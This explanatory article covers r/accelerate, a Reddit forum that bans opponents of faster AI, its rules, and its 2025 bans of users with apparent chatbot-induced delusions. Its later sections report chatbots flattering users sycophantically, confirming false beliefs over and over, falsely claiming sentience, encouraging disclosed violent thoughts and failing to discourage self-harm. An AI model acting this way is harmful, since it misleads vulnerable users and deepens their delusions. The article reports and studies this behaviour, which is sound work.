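# r/accelerate: the Reddit community that bans opponents of faster AI

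## What is r/accelerate, and why did it split from r/singularity?

r/accelerate is a discussion forum on the website Reddit for people who want artificial intelligence (AI) to advance faster. The volunteers who run it turn away people who want AI slowed down or stopped. Its founders meant it as an alternative to r/singularity, an older and far larger Reddit forum about the future of AI, which they thought had grown too sceptical of the technology. Reporters took notice in 2025, when r/accelerate's moderators banned more than 100 users who seemed to have fallen into delusions through their conversations with chatbots.

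### How a subreddit works

Reddit is a collection of forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Almost any user can create one and become its first moderator, a volunteer who can set rules, remove posts and ban people. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 25 forums that discuss AI or fight about it, notes that each subreddit has its own moderators and norms. Reddit the company also sets site-wide rules and can close a whole subreddit, as it did with r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump (Vanian, 2020, *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*).

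A ban by moderators is much narrower and covers only one subreddit. The banned user can still read that subreddit but can't post or comment in it, and can still post elsewhere on Reddit. Moderators have wide latitude over the grounds for a ban. In his talk *Community fission*, Joseph Reagle includes a case in which the moderators of a dating-advice community banned a woman for joining a discussion in an unrelated subreddit.

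Reddit users who dislike a forum's direction can easily start another with different rules, while keeping their accounts and their membership of the old one. Some groups leave Reddit altogether. Reagle quotes a member of one such group who was pleased in 2022 that "we have our own servers".

Subreddits have very different rules about AI. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of creative communities on Reddit, found that some ban AI-generated work and others limit it, for instance to one post per user per week. At r/aiArt, a forum for AI-generated pictures, users may not question whether an image came from an AI tool. In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a forum for freely shared software, moved to keep out projects coded by AI, according to *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026). One-sided rules about AI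 are therefore not unusual on Reddit, but these mostly govern what people post, whereas r/accelerate's moderators exclude people based on what they want to happen to AI.

### The singularity and r/singularity

The singularity is a hypothesised point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. Riley Harris, summarising a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes the mechanism usually proposed. People build an AI system that can improve itself. Each round of improvement makes the system better at improving itself, so the next round goes further, and after enough rounds (perhaps very quick ones) it is much smarter than the average human.

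People have drawn opposite conclusions from the idea of the singularity. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* traces the idea from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who took it as a warning and built a movement partly around preventing the disaster. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* explains that optimists expect the same event to bring a utopia of abundance. A forum about the singularity can therefore attract both people who want it and people who fear it.

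r/singularity dates from 28 January 2008, and r/Futurology, a broader forum about the future, from 12 December 2011, according to Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*. So r/singularity was almost 15 years old when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes it in neutral terms, as a technology forum for discussing AI, the future of humanity and speculative questions about how both might change.

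r/singularity had more than 955,000 members by mid-2023, according to *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits, gathered in roughly the first six months after ChatGPT's release. One in five came from r/singularity, nearly three times as many as from r/technology, which ranked second.

Two undated directories give later and much higher counts. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To* has r/singularity at 3,809,357 members, and The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* at roughly 4.0 million, with about 240,000 joining in the past year. Membership has therefore about quadrupled since mid-2023. (A member is any account that has subscribed, including those whose owners stopped visiting long ago, so the number of active participants is certainly far smaller.)

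### The founders' complaint, and whether it was true

r/accelerate was founded as a "pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to more skeptical ..." such as r/singularity and r/futurology, according to Latin Times (2025). The article doesn't include a founding date or the founder's name, and the one moderator it quotes is anonymous. The forum was running by mid-2025, when it made the bans reported in 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*.

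The same complaint appears in Notifier's directory, in the description of a forum with 125 members. Like r/accelerate, that forum presents itself as a pro-singularity, pro-AI alternative to r/singularity and r/futurology, and also to r/technology and r/artificial. It says they "became overpopulated with" certain people, but the directory's shortened text omits who they are. The wording is close enough to the Latin Times phrase that the two probably have a common origin. Notifier omits the names of the forums it lists, so this one could be an imitator of r/accelerate, an offshoot, or an earlier attempt by r/accelerate's founders.

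This account comes entirely from people who had already decided to leave. There is less independent evidence, and it differs between the two older forums.

Qi and colleagues had ChatGPT label each comment in their collection as positive, neutral or negative about AI. Checked against 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is decent but leaves a fair number of errors. r/Futurology, r/technology and r/artificial leaned negative, while r/singularity leaned positive. So the founders were right about r/Futurology as early as the first half of 2023. They would have been wrong about r/singularity at that point, so if it did turn sceptical, it did so later.

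The best independent sign that r/singularity did turn is a single comment on LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about AI risk. A user called Convolutions wrote that r/singularity was "much more safety-pilled compared to six months ago", meaning that more of its users had become concerned about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Convolutions also mentioned "traditionally very accelerationist communities" becoming less so. Convolutions welcomed the change and had no reason to echo the founders' grievance, so the remark is stronger evidence than another complaint from their side would be. It is still one person's impression, and LessWrong gives only the comment's age in months, so it is hard to date relative to the founding of r/accelerate.

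The larger studies do little to settle the matter:

- Pessianzadeh and colleagues classified 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits, from November 2022 to June 2025. Trust in generative AI accounted for roughly 30–35% of posts in most months and distrust for 20–30%, with no lasting swing towards distrust. But this pools all the forums, and most of the trust at issue was about whether the tools work. A person can trust a chatbot to write code and still want its makers to slow down.
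- Zhang and colleagues class r/singularity as a general AI forum, as opposed to one devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI. In their four general forums, 4.4% of posts were toxic (rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away), against 30.0% in the polarised ones. Only about a ninth of the general posts came from r/singularity, so the low figure mostly describes r/ChatGPT and others.
- At r/ChatGPT, the share of posts about societal impacts, risks and controversies barely moved over three years, from 4.5% to 4.4%, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). Posts about societal collapse or existential threats went from 1.9% to 1.3%. If r/singularity did grow more worried, it wasn't simply following its largest neighbour.

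The Hive Index also lists "hate" and "tired" among r/singularity's popular topics. These labels seem consistent with the founders' account, but they can't show a change because the index gives no labels from an earlier period.

There is reason to think the founders were at least partly right. Half of American adults say they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, in a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. A forum for singularity enthusiasts that takes in three million newcomers will probably drift towards the opinions of the general public, even if none of the original members change their minds. If so, the founders noticed a real change, though what they experienced as a takeover by sceptics may have been mostly an influx of people with ordinary opinions. This explanation is a guess. Testing it would require measuring opinion in r/singularity alone, month by month,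 ideally with older and newer accounts separated.

### Decels, doomers and Luddites

Three insults recur in arguments among AI enthusiasts, and r/accelerate's rules are hard to follow without them.

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist", someone who wants AI slowed or stopped. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* suggests that it is also a play on "incel", the label for men who resent their lack of sexual partners, which would partly explain why it is insulting. The word spread with effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for faster technological progress whose members bonded partly over "shared scorn" for decels and doomers, according to DT Next's *The Automation Race*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto echoes the movement's picture of good accelerationists fighting evil decelerationists, according to 404 Media's *Marc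 Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*.

A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. People often pair the word with "decel", which means someone who wants AI development to slow down. But a doomer can think a pause would be useless or make things worse, and a decel can want one to protect jobs without expecting a catastrophe.

The term "Luddite" is much older and comes from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* argues that they were skilled craftsmen who didn't hate technology itself, but objected to a few owners using the machines to take control of their livelihoods. People now use the word to mock anyone who questions technology, mostly without this history in mind. Michigan Public's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) gives the example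 of David Friedberg, a tech investor and White House adviser, who dismissed the expectation that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea".

### Whom the rules exclude

The fullest statement of the rules appears in Notifier's directory, again without a forum name. The blurb of a forum with 30,911 members begins "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" and describes a "Techno-Accelerationist", "Singularitarian" and "AI Maximalist" community, one that wants technology to speed up, expects the singularity and favours as much AI as possible. This is very probably r/accelerate, though that is an inference. The outlook matches, and no other forum on the list with that outlook is close to that size.

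The blurb seems to bar people who campaign for slowing AI down, but not people who doubt that powerful AI is close or who worry about its risks. In the ordinary meaning of the words, a member who expects human-level AI in 2060 and wishes it were sooner is neither a Luddite nor a decel. The blurb's opening list doesn't mention doomers, so a member who fears a catastrophe but opposes a pause would seem to be allowed too. The next sentence starts "We exclude anyone advocating", which also suggests that the ban covers advocacy rather than doubt or fear, but the directory cuts the text off before saying what members can't advocate.

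The 125-member forum has a stricter stated rule, "No decels or neutrals allowed," which excludes even people with no position. The larger forum's blurb doesn't exclude neutrals.

Still, moderators decide how to apply these words, and "anti-AI" is vague enough to cover much ordinary criticism. Neither Notifier nor Latin Times gives an example of a ban for arguing against AI, so it is unclear how r/accelerate treats a regular member who keeps raising safety concerns. The narrow reading, which bans only advocacy of slowing down, fits the wording better. It is harder to say whether moderators follow the wording in practice, or whether such a rule is a good idea.

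### Size and content

If the 30,911-member forum is r/accelerate, then r/singularity had about 123 times as many members in the same listing. The listing is undated, but it is probably older than The Hive Index's because its count for r/singularity is lower, and r/accelerate may well have grown since. Either way, "split" slightly overstates what happened. A small group started a separate forum, probably without most of r/singularity's members noticing, and users could belong to both.

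Little has been written about what r/accelerate's members post from day to day. Reporters covered the subreddit because of its delusion bans, so the posts they describe are the ones moderators were removing, by users who believed they had built a god or unlocked spiritual truths with a chatbot. Researchers have mostly studied other communities. Zhang and colleagues screened 74 subreddits, but r/accelerate was not among them, perhaps because they searched for terms like "AI art theft", "ban AI" and "poison AI", which are more common in arguments about art and data than in discussions of the singularity. They did study four pro-AI forums, but 94.3% of the posts they analysed from those came from r/DefendingAIArt, whose users argue about AI-generated pictures and are a poor guide to how people waiting for superhuman AI behave.

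## Is there a good case for banning decels?

There is a reasonable case, though it is stronger on r/accelerate's right to set the rule than on whether the rule is good for its members. A small hobby forum can fairly choose who takes part, and people who want AI slowed down have plenty of other places to argue for it. The claim that a ban improves discussion has weaker support, and a rule against disruptive behaviour might bring most of the same benefit. The founders' published case is short (they thought the older forums had become too sceptical), so most of the arguments below are about forums in general or come from moderators elsewhere.

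### A forum with a purpose

People should be able to gather around a shared interest without defending it to every visitor. A climbing club doesn't have to let someone who wants climbing outlawed speak at every meeting. *The Federalists of the Internet?*, a law review article on Reddit's moderation, applies a version of this argument to whole platforms, saying that local moderators know what their members consider off topic and that separate rules for separate communities leave room for people with different ideologies. r/accelerate's rule applies only within r/accelerate, and it would be far worse if Reddit itself barred arguments for a pause in AI development.

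But a decel who argues for a pause isn't really off topic, because the speed of AI progress is the forum's central subject. The moderators object to the conclusion. Other subreddits have banned tiresome subjects without taking sides. r/programming's moderators announced a trial ban for April on everything to do with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content*. That ban covered enthusiasts and critics alike. One rule quoted in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* forbids posts on either side of the question of whether AI art is art. A similar rule at r/accelerate would spare members who are tired of the whole argument over slowing down, but it would also bar posts that mock decels.

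Members of r/accelerate have a fair complaint when they say they are tired of arguing with decels. If every thread about a new model turns into a dispute over whether the model should exist, they can't discuss much else. Someone who has already considered and rejected the case for a pause gains little from hearing it again, though each newcomer who raises it probably thinks it is new. Moderators also have reason to expect opponents to do more than argue, since Zhang and colleagues found that both sides of the wider conflict over AI used Reddit's reporting and voting tools against each other.

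Banning opponents doesn't necessarily end the quarrel with them, however. In the pro-AI forums that Zhang and colleagues studied, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. Most of those posts came from a forum about AI art, and the figure is a share of toxic posts, not of all posts, so r/accelerate could be much calmer.

Some forums have a better reason to exclude people because their members face harassment. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a subreddit for people with AI companions, describes members who hide these relationships from the people around them. One member wrote in a post addressed to harassers that people were leaving the group. r/accelerate's members are less exposed. They may be ridiculed for wanting faster AI, but rich and influential people such as Marc Andreessen want it too.

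### Do newcomers swamp a small forum?

r/singularity's growth is central to the founders' complaint, and the closest well-studied comparison is r/antiwork, a subreddit for criticism of work. It had 80,000 members at the start of 2020 and more than 200,000 within a year. After news outlets began covering its viral posts in October 2021, it gained over 330,000 more in two weeks, a rise of 57%. Long-standing members complained that discussion of how society could function without unnecessary labour had given way to screenshots of people quitting their jobs.

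In *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore*, Medlar, Liu and Głowacka (2022) tested this complaint on 304,096 posts and about 12.1 million comments from January 2019 to July 2022. They split the data into the periods before the press coverage, during the surge, and after a moderator's widely criticised interview on Fox News in January 2022. For each period they ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. Quitting, Reddit itself and mental health were the top three topics in every period. Seventeen topics appeared in all three periods and made up between 60.6% and 74.1% of the content. They concluded that the newcomers had caused no major shift in what people discussed.

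This is evidence against swamping, but the detailed results support the old members' view more than that conclusion does. The topic with the keywords "capitalism", "ubi" (universal basic income) and "socialism" fell from 6.9% of the discussion in the first period to 3.6% in the last. A topic about raises and bonuses, which the model hadn't picked out before, made up 5.8% in the last period. That looks a lot like radical critics of work losing ground to people who wanted better jobs, though the percentages are only loosely comparable because Medlar and colleagues fitted a separate model to each period. They also had no data from before 2019, when the forum was smaller and more focused, and they acknowledge that earlier data might have shown a larger change.

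A bigger problem for r/accelerate is that a topic model measures what people talk about, not which side they are on. r/singularity's users could go from longing for superhuman AI to dreading it while discussing nearly the same topics. So the r/antiwork result gives some reason to distrust old members' nostalgia in general, but it can't refute the founders' particular claim.

Medlar and colleagues also summarise earlier research, which is mixed:

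- Lin and colleagues looked at subreddits that Reddit had made default subscriptions for new accounts. Upvotes dipped and soon recovered, and complaints about low-quality posts didn't become more frequent.
- Chan and colleagues found that sudden spikes in users disrupt small communities more than large ones.
- Kiene and colleagues interviewed people from r/nosleep, who credited active moderators and a shared sense of community for the forum's survival of a long surge.

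The second and third findings support firm moderation at a forum of r/accelerate's size, but not banning people for their opinions, since moderators can be just as active in enforcing rules about behaviour.

r/antiwork's worst moment came from its own leadership. Comments fell by 46.2% on 29 January 2022, a few days after the Fox interview. Unhappy members had by then founded r/WorkReform, which gained over 400,000 subscribers within 24 hours. A moderator's blunder did more visible damage in a week than the newcomers had done in three months.

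### Who loses from a ban

The people whom r/accelerate excludes lose very little. Oliver Habryka, the chief moderator of LessWrong, has made a similar argument about his own site. He is comfortable running it with few checks on his power because there are "many other places on the internet" for discussion. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, a rebuttal by a LessWrong user, replies that Habryka had endorsed the goal of making the site the single shared place for its community's conversation, so losing access to it is worse than losing access to an ordinary website. This is a decent objection in LessWrong's case, but it has almost no force against r/accelerate, since decels can still post in the far larger r/singularity.

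Members who stay may lose more than those who are banned. *The epistemic cost of maximizing signal to noise*, a LessWrong post about moderation, accepts removing spam and trolling but considers it harmful to remove controversial, well-argued hypotheses. A ban on advocacy removes careful arguments for a pause along with lazy insults. Members can still read the careful arguments elsewhere, but they miss having the author answer their replies. The Motte, a discussion community that left Reddit for its own site, takes the opposite approach. Its founding statement, quoted in *Community fission*, invites users to test ideas "in a court of people who don't all share the same biases".

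Opponents might not do much to correct members' beliefs. *Non-Polar Opposites* (Efstratiou, Blackburn and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment in which Twitter users followed bots that posted opposing views. About six weeks later, these users were more entrenched in their original opinions. Another study it reviews found that people on Reddit were less likely to talk to the other side again after a hostile exchange. Allowing opponents into r/accelerate might have produced more anger without improving members' beliefs.

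The opposite worry is that like-minded forums breed hostility. To test this, Efstratiou and colleagues analysed 421 million comments by 5.97 million users in 918 political subreddits, from 2006 to 2019. They grouped the subreddits into 16 communities and assigned each user to the community where they commented most. They used software to score rudeness and checked whether users who made a larger share of their comments in their own community were ruder in others.

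The results depended heavily on the pair of communities. In some pairs, toxic comments were up to 2.5 times more likely to come from users who mostly stayed in their home community. In others they were less likely to, by a factor of up to nearly 70, though moderators removing comments may explain some of this. The most common relationship between communities was indifference, at 21%.

The study applies only weakly to r/accelerate. It covers politics, ends almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and measures hostility rather than belief. It also measures how users chose to divide their time, not the effect of banning opponents. Still, it makes confident predictions in either direction look unwise.

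r/The_Donald is a gloomier example. A researcher quoted in *Community fission* says that users became more toxic and more radical after they moved to a site of their own, and kept getting more toxic over time. But Reddit had closed their forum, and they moved to a place beyond Reddit's rules. r/accelerate's members are still on Reddit and can comment in r/singularity the same afternoon.

The most certain drawback of a ban is that it makes agreement look stronger than it is. If moderators remove the people who disagree, the remaining members will see near-unanimity whether or not the arguments are good. Newer members, who never saw the removals, are especially likely to take that agreement at face value. In a mild parallel, *My Boyfriend is AI* describes members of an AI companionship community comparing their numbers to a city's population to counter the idea that the practice is fringe.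 A forum with tens of thousands of subscribers can seem to represent the public even when its views are unusual.

### Where the line falls

The word "decel" covers people who agree on very little. One person wants a permanent worldwide halt, another wants a six-month delay for a single dangerous system, and a third wants to slow the automation of her own trade while speeding up AI in medicine. The full title of *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) calls such views "plural". A rule against "decels" has to ignore the differences between them, and in practice a moderator decides which of these three people the label fits.

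r/opensource ran into this problem from the other side in October 2026. Its new rule went beyond code written by AI and also shut out projects that use AI or are meant for it, as reported by Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*. Asked how moderators would tell a project mostly coded by AI from one whose author used AI to check for bugs, the moderator who announced the rule replied that there was no "objective" way to do it. Other requirements arrived at the same time. A project had to be at least a year old and have roughly three or more contributors, which excluded a user who had maintained a package alone for nine years without any AI. People who couldn't speak English had to go elsewhere, because moderators couldn't distinguish AI-written posts from AI-translated ones.

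The moderators had a practical motive. They estimated that they received 20 messages a day from people asking for exceptions, and they made asking for one after a failed attempt to post grounds for a permanent ban. But problems with the policy emerged within days. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026), a critical account, reports that on 26 October a moderator promised adjustments and said that Linux, the best-known open-source project, would remain welcome. A second moderator, who had seen no sign of consultation beforehand, left the team. Users set up r/TrueOpenSource and r/OpenSourceAIAllowed.

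r/opensource's ban would still let an AI enthusiast post a hand-written project that met the other conditions, whereas a decel can't make their case at r/accelerate at all. But r/accelerate's rule is probably easier to apply, because people who campaign against AI tend to say so, while AI-assisted code often looks like any other code. The hard cases at r/accelerate are regular members with one or two reservations.

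Those members may leave even if they aren't banned. *Codeberg divides*, a blog post about a code-hosting site's new restrictions on AI-written projects, predicts that under a vague rule "the center will leave". It recommends that the site write rules against spam and wasted resources if those are the real objection. r/accelerate's moderators could likewise forbid derailing threads, repeating an argument across unrelated posts or insulting members.

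Arguments over the rules can also be useful. In a thesis on subreddits about particular places, Barnett found that moderation didn't significantly change the topics discussed, but gave users a way to negotiate what counted as relevant. r/accelerate's rule excludes the people most likely to contest it.

### Banning someone for conduct

The alternative is to ban people for their conduct rather than their opinions, as LessWrong did in 2025 when it banned Said Achmiz, a prolific critic of other users' posts. Habryka defended the ban in a post of about 9,000 words and said he had spent around 100 hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. He thought Achmiz demanded a lot of effort from authors while making little himself, and implied that they had done something wrong if they didn't answer.

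Achmiz disputed most of this. He denied that any top author had cited him as a main reason for not posting. Habryka then quoted one who had kept an essay off the site specifically to avoid him, and Achmiz conceded only that example. Habryka also cited another moderator's recollection of seven complaints from well-established users, one of whom had named Achmiz as the reason for leaving. Achmiz thought the moderators had milder options, such as a better tool for ignoring users or sections with different standards of rigour.

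*Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* goes further and argues that Habryka treated criticism itself as an offence. It points out that he objected to the dismissive tone of some comments without asking whether the dismissals were correct. This is a serious problem for conduct rules in general, because persistent critics are often annoying, and a moderator who dislikes the criticism can easily find fault with how it is expressed. But Habryka gave examples, so Achmiz and others could check them and dispute any they thought were wrong. There is much less to check when the stated reason for a ban is that someone is a decel.

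The strongest point in favour of r/accelerate's approach may be that it takes moderators little time. Unpaid moderators can't spend 100 hours a year on each difficult user, and a ban on a whole position saves them from judging anyone's manners. However, a rule that gives people one warning for dragging the same argument into unrelated threads would take nearly as little time and would let polite decels stay.

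## Why did it ban users with AI-induced delusions in 2025?

r/accelerate's moderators banned these users for posting about gods, secret knowledge and astonishing discoveries, which they seemed to have arrived at through conversations with chatbots. The moderators blamed the chatbots for flattering people who were already unstable. Later research supports much of this explanation, though nobody has shown that a chatbot can cause delusions in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. The bans were a reasonable way to protect the forum, but they probably did little for the people banned.

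An "AI-induced delusion" is a false, often grandiose belief that long chatbot conversations appear to have contributed to. The term isn't a clinical diagnosis, and in 2025 nobody knew whether chatbots actually caused these delusions.

### From a Reddit thread to the bans

Public attention began with a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", which Rolling Stone reported on in early May 2025. A 27-year-old teacher wrote that her partner thought ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe. She read his chat logs and found the chatbot "talking to him as if he is the next messiah", according to Slashdot's *After Reddit Thread on 'ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis', OpenAI Rolls Back GPT4o Update*. Many replies described similar changes in loved ones. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes the Rolling Stone article, in which the teacher said her partner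 first used ChatGPT to organise his day and fell under its spell in four or five weeks.

Some weeks later, r/accelerate's moderators announced that they had been quietly banning people of this kind. 404 Media first reported the story, and other outlets, including Fast Company and Latin Times, soon covered it. The banned users believed that they had made an incredible discovery, created a god, become a god, or developed "recursive AI", a vague term for AI that feeds back on itself. One moderator called chatbots "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery) that work on "unstable and narcissistic personalities".

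The moderators said they had banned "over 100" users. 404 Media describes this as a running total, with an "uptick" in the month of the announcement, while Latin Times places all the bans "in recent weeks". 404 Media's account is more credible, since it reported the announcement first and Latin Times drew on its coverage. If it is right, some of the bans came before the uptick, and the total can't show how fast the problem was growing. The total also depends on volunteers' judgments about which accounts were delusional, and no outsider audited it.

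### "Neural Howlround"

The moderators called these users "Neural Howlround" posters. Howlround is the screech a sound system makes when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. The label comes from *'Neural howlround' in large language models* (Drake, 2025), which an independent researcher self-published without peer review.

Drake writes about a possible fault inside an AI system, not delusions in its users. In Drake's account, the system favours certain responses and weights them more heavily each time it produces them. Eventually they crowd out everything else, and the system treats new information as further support for them. Drake suspects that standing instructions, such as those about tone, could start this loop if the system reapplied them at every turn.

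The evidence for this is thin. Drake cites observations from using AI agents and illustrates the proposed remedy with sample values instead of measurements. The central formula adds a boost to the probability of an output, so the result can exceed 1.

The moderators had borrowed a decent metaphor, but the feedback loop that worried them includes the user. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but the text it responds to changes, and the user writes much of that text.

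### How flattery could feed a delusion

The usual explanation starts with training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company adjusts a model after its initial training. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. If people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, the model learns sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and endorse what they say whether or not they are right.

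OpenAI made this problem worse in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began a full rollback the next day. In an earlier statement,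 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

In the case of the teacher's partner, the ordinary version of GPT-4o is a likelier cause than the withdrawn update that press coverage often linked to the delusions. The update was fully live for only about two days before OpenAI started to correct it, whereas the partner had changed over four or five weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the model's sycophancy risks "for a while".

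Long conversations also contribute to these delusions. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including the user's theory and the chatbot's earlier praise for it. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The user then asks the chatbot whether the ideas are real, and it says they are. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, spent three weeks and 300 hours convinced that he had found formulas for cracking encryption and building levitation machines. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether his ideas were real, and each time it assured him they were, according to an Ars Technica article quoted by Pam (2025) in *With AI chatbots, Big Tech is moving fast and breaking people*.

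Repeated reassurance can make a very unlikely idea seem probable. Suppose someone thinks their formula has a one in 1,000 chance of working, and believes a chatbot is twice as likely to reassure them if the formula works as if it doesn't. After ten reassurances, they should think the formula slightly more likely than not to work. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, the reassurances are no evidence that the formula works. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to make the stronger argument that sycophancy can mislead even a reasoner who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

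Real users also have trouble noticing the flattery. In Stanford experiments described in United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket*, participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, even though the sycophantic ones made them more morally dogmatic.

### Inside the conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence about these spirals. It draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched human labels almost as closely as the researchers' labels matched one another's.

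More than 80% of the chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

These findings closely match the moderators' description. But the study has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show that sycophancy caused the harm. Chatbots may flatter nearly everyone this much but seriously harm only a few.

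A follow-up paper, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tested whether other models would behave better in the same situations. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 harmed users, gave each model the text up to a user's message, and had an AI judge score the reply. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. The original replies scored 86.2%, but the researchers had picked those conversations because they were harmful, so GPT-4o's rerun is the fairer baseline. Progress was uneven across companies, and a version of Grok 4.20 still scored about 70%.

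Chatbots also seem to become less safe in longer conversations. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate at which they failed to discourage self-harm when users expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Another 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for similar behaviour earlier in the conversation. They found no clear effect on sycophancy itself, so a build-up of flattery is probably not the full explanation.

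### How common are such cases?

Serious cases appear to affect only a tiny share of ChatGPT users, but that is still a lot of people. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, according to Michigan Public (2026). With 700 million users, roughly ChatGPT's total in July 2025, that would be about 490,000 people a week. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so this figure doesn't measure how many people it harmed.

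The number from medical records is much smaller. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, then read the matches. In 28 patients, or 0.013%, chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse.

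Bergson and colleagues say their Vanderbilt figure "converges" with OpenAI's, which seems wrong because OpenAI counts users with possible symptoms, whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt study counts patients whose clinicians recorded a harmful chatbot interaction. The Vanderbilt figure is probably too low, because many clinicians don't ask about chatbots. Olsen and colleagues' earlier review of psychiatric case notes found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

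Milder experiences are much more common among vulnerable people. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Among those who scored high on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed with each item about delusion-related experiences with AI. Of the AI users in this group, 22.0% used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk users. Because participants were surveyed only once, the results can't show whether chatbots worsen symptoms or people with symptoms turn to chatbots.

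### Cause or amplifier?

The evidence suggests that chatbots more often amplify existing symptoms than cause new ones. In the Vanderbilt records, the researchers judged that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. In another six, AI had become the subject of the delusion.

For 17 of the 28 patients (61%), the episode was their first, compared with 18% of patients whose chatbot use was neutral. This doesn't show that chatbots start psychosis. Psychotic illness often begins in the late teens to mid-twenties, and people of that age are also among the keenest users of AI, so some of them will be talking to a chatbot when they first become ill, whatever it tells them. Most of the 28 had also had psychiatric treatment before, so "first episode" doesn't mean they had been well.

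Single cases are just as hard to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. That is plainly harmful, but drugs were also involved. News reports include people with no known history of mental illness, though this information often comes from the people themselves. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established a causal relationship.

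The moderators were therefore broadly right that chatbots were reinforcing beliefs in vulnerable people, and they said so before most of this research existed. Their claim about "narcissistic personalities" has no comparable support. Grandiose ideas can be a symptom of mania or psychosis and don't show what someone's personality was like beforehand.

### Were the bans a good response?

The bans were probably right for the forum. A few people posting long chatbot-written revelations can take over a small subreddit, and arguing with them is unlikely to help. Leaving the posts up might also do harm. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, pointed to earlier cases in which people became delusional after others online affirmed their beliefs, according to EnterpriseAM's *The dark side of AI flattery*. A forum full of people who expect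 superhuman AI soon could easily provide that kind of affirmation.

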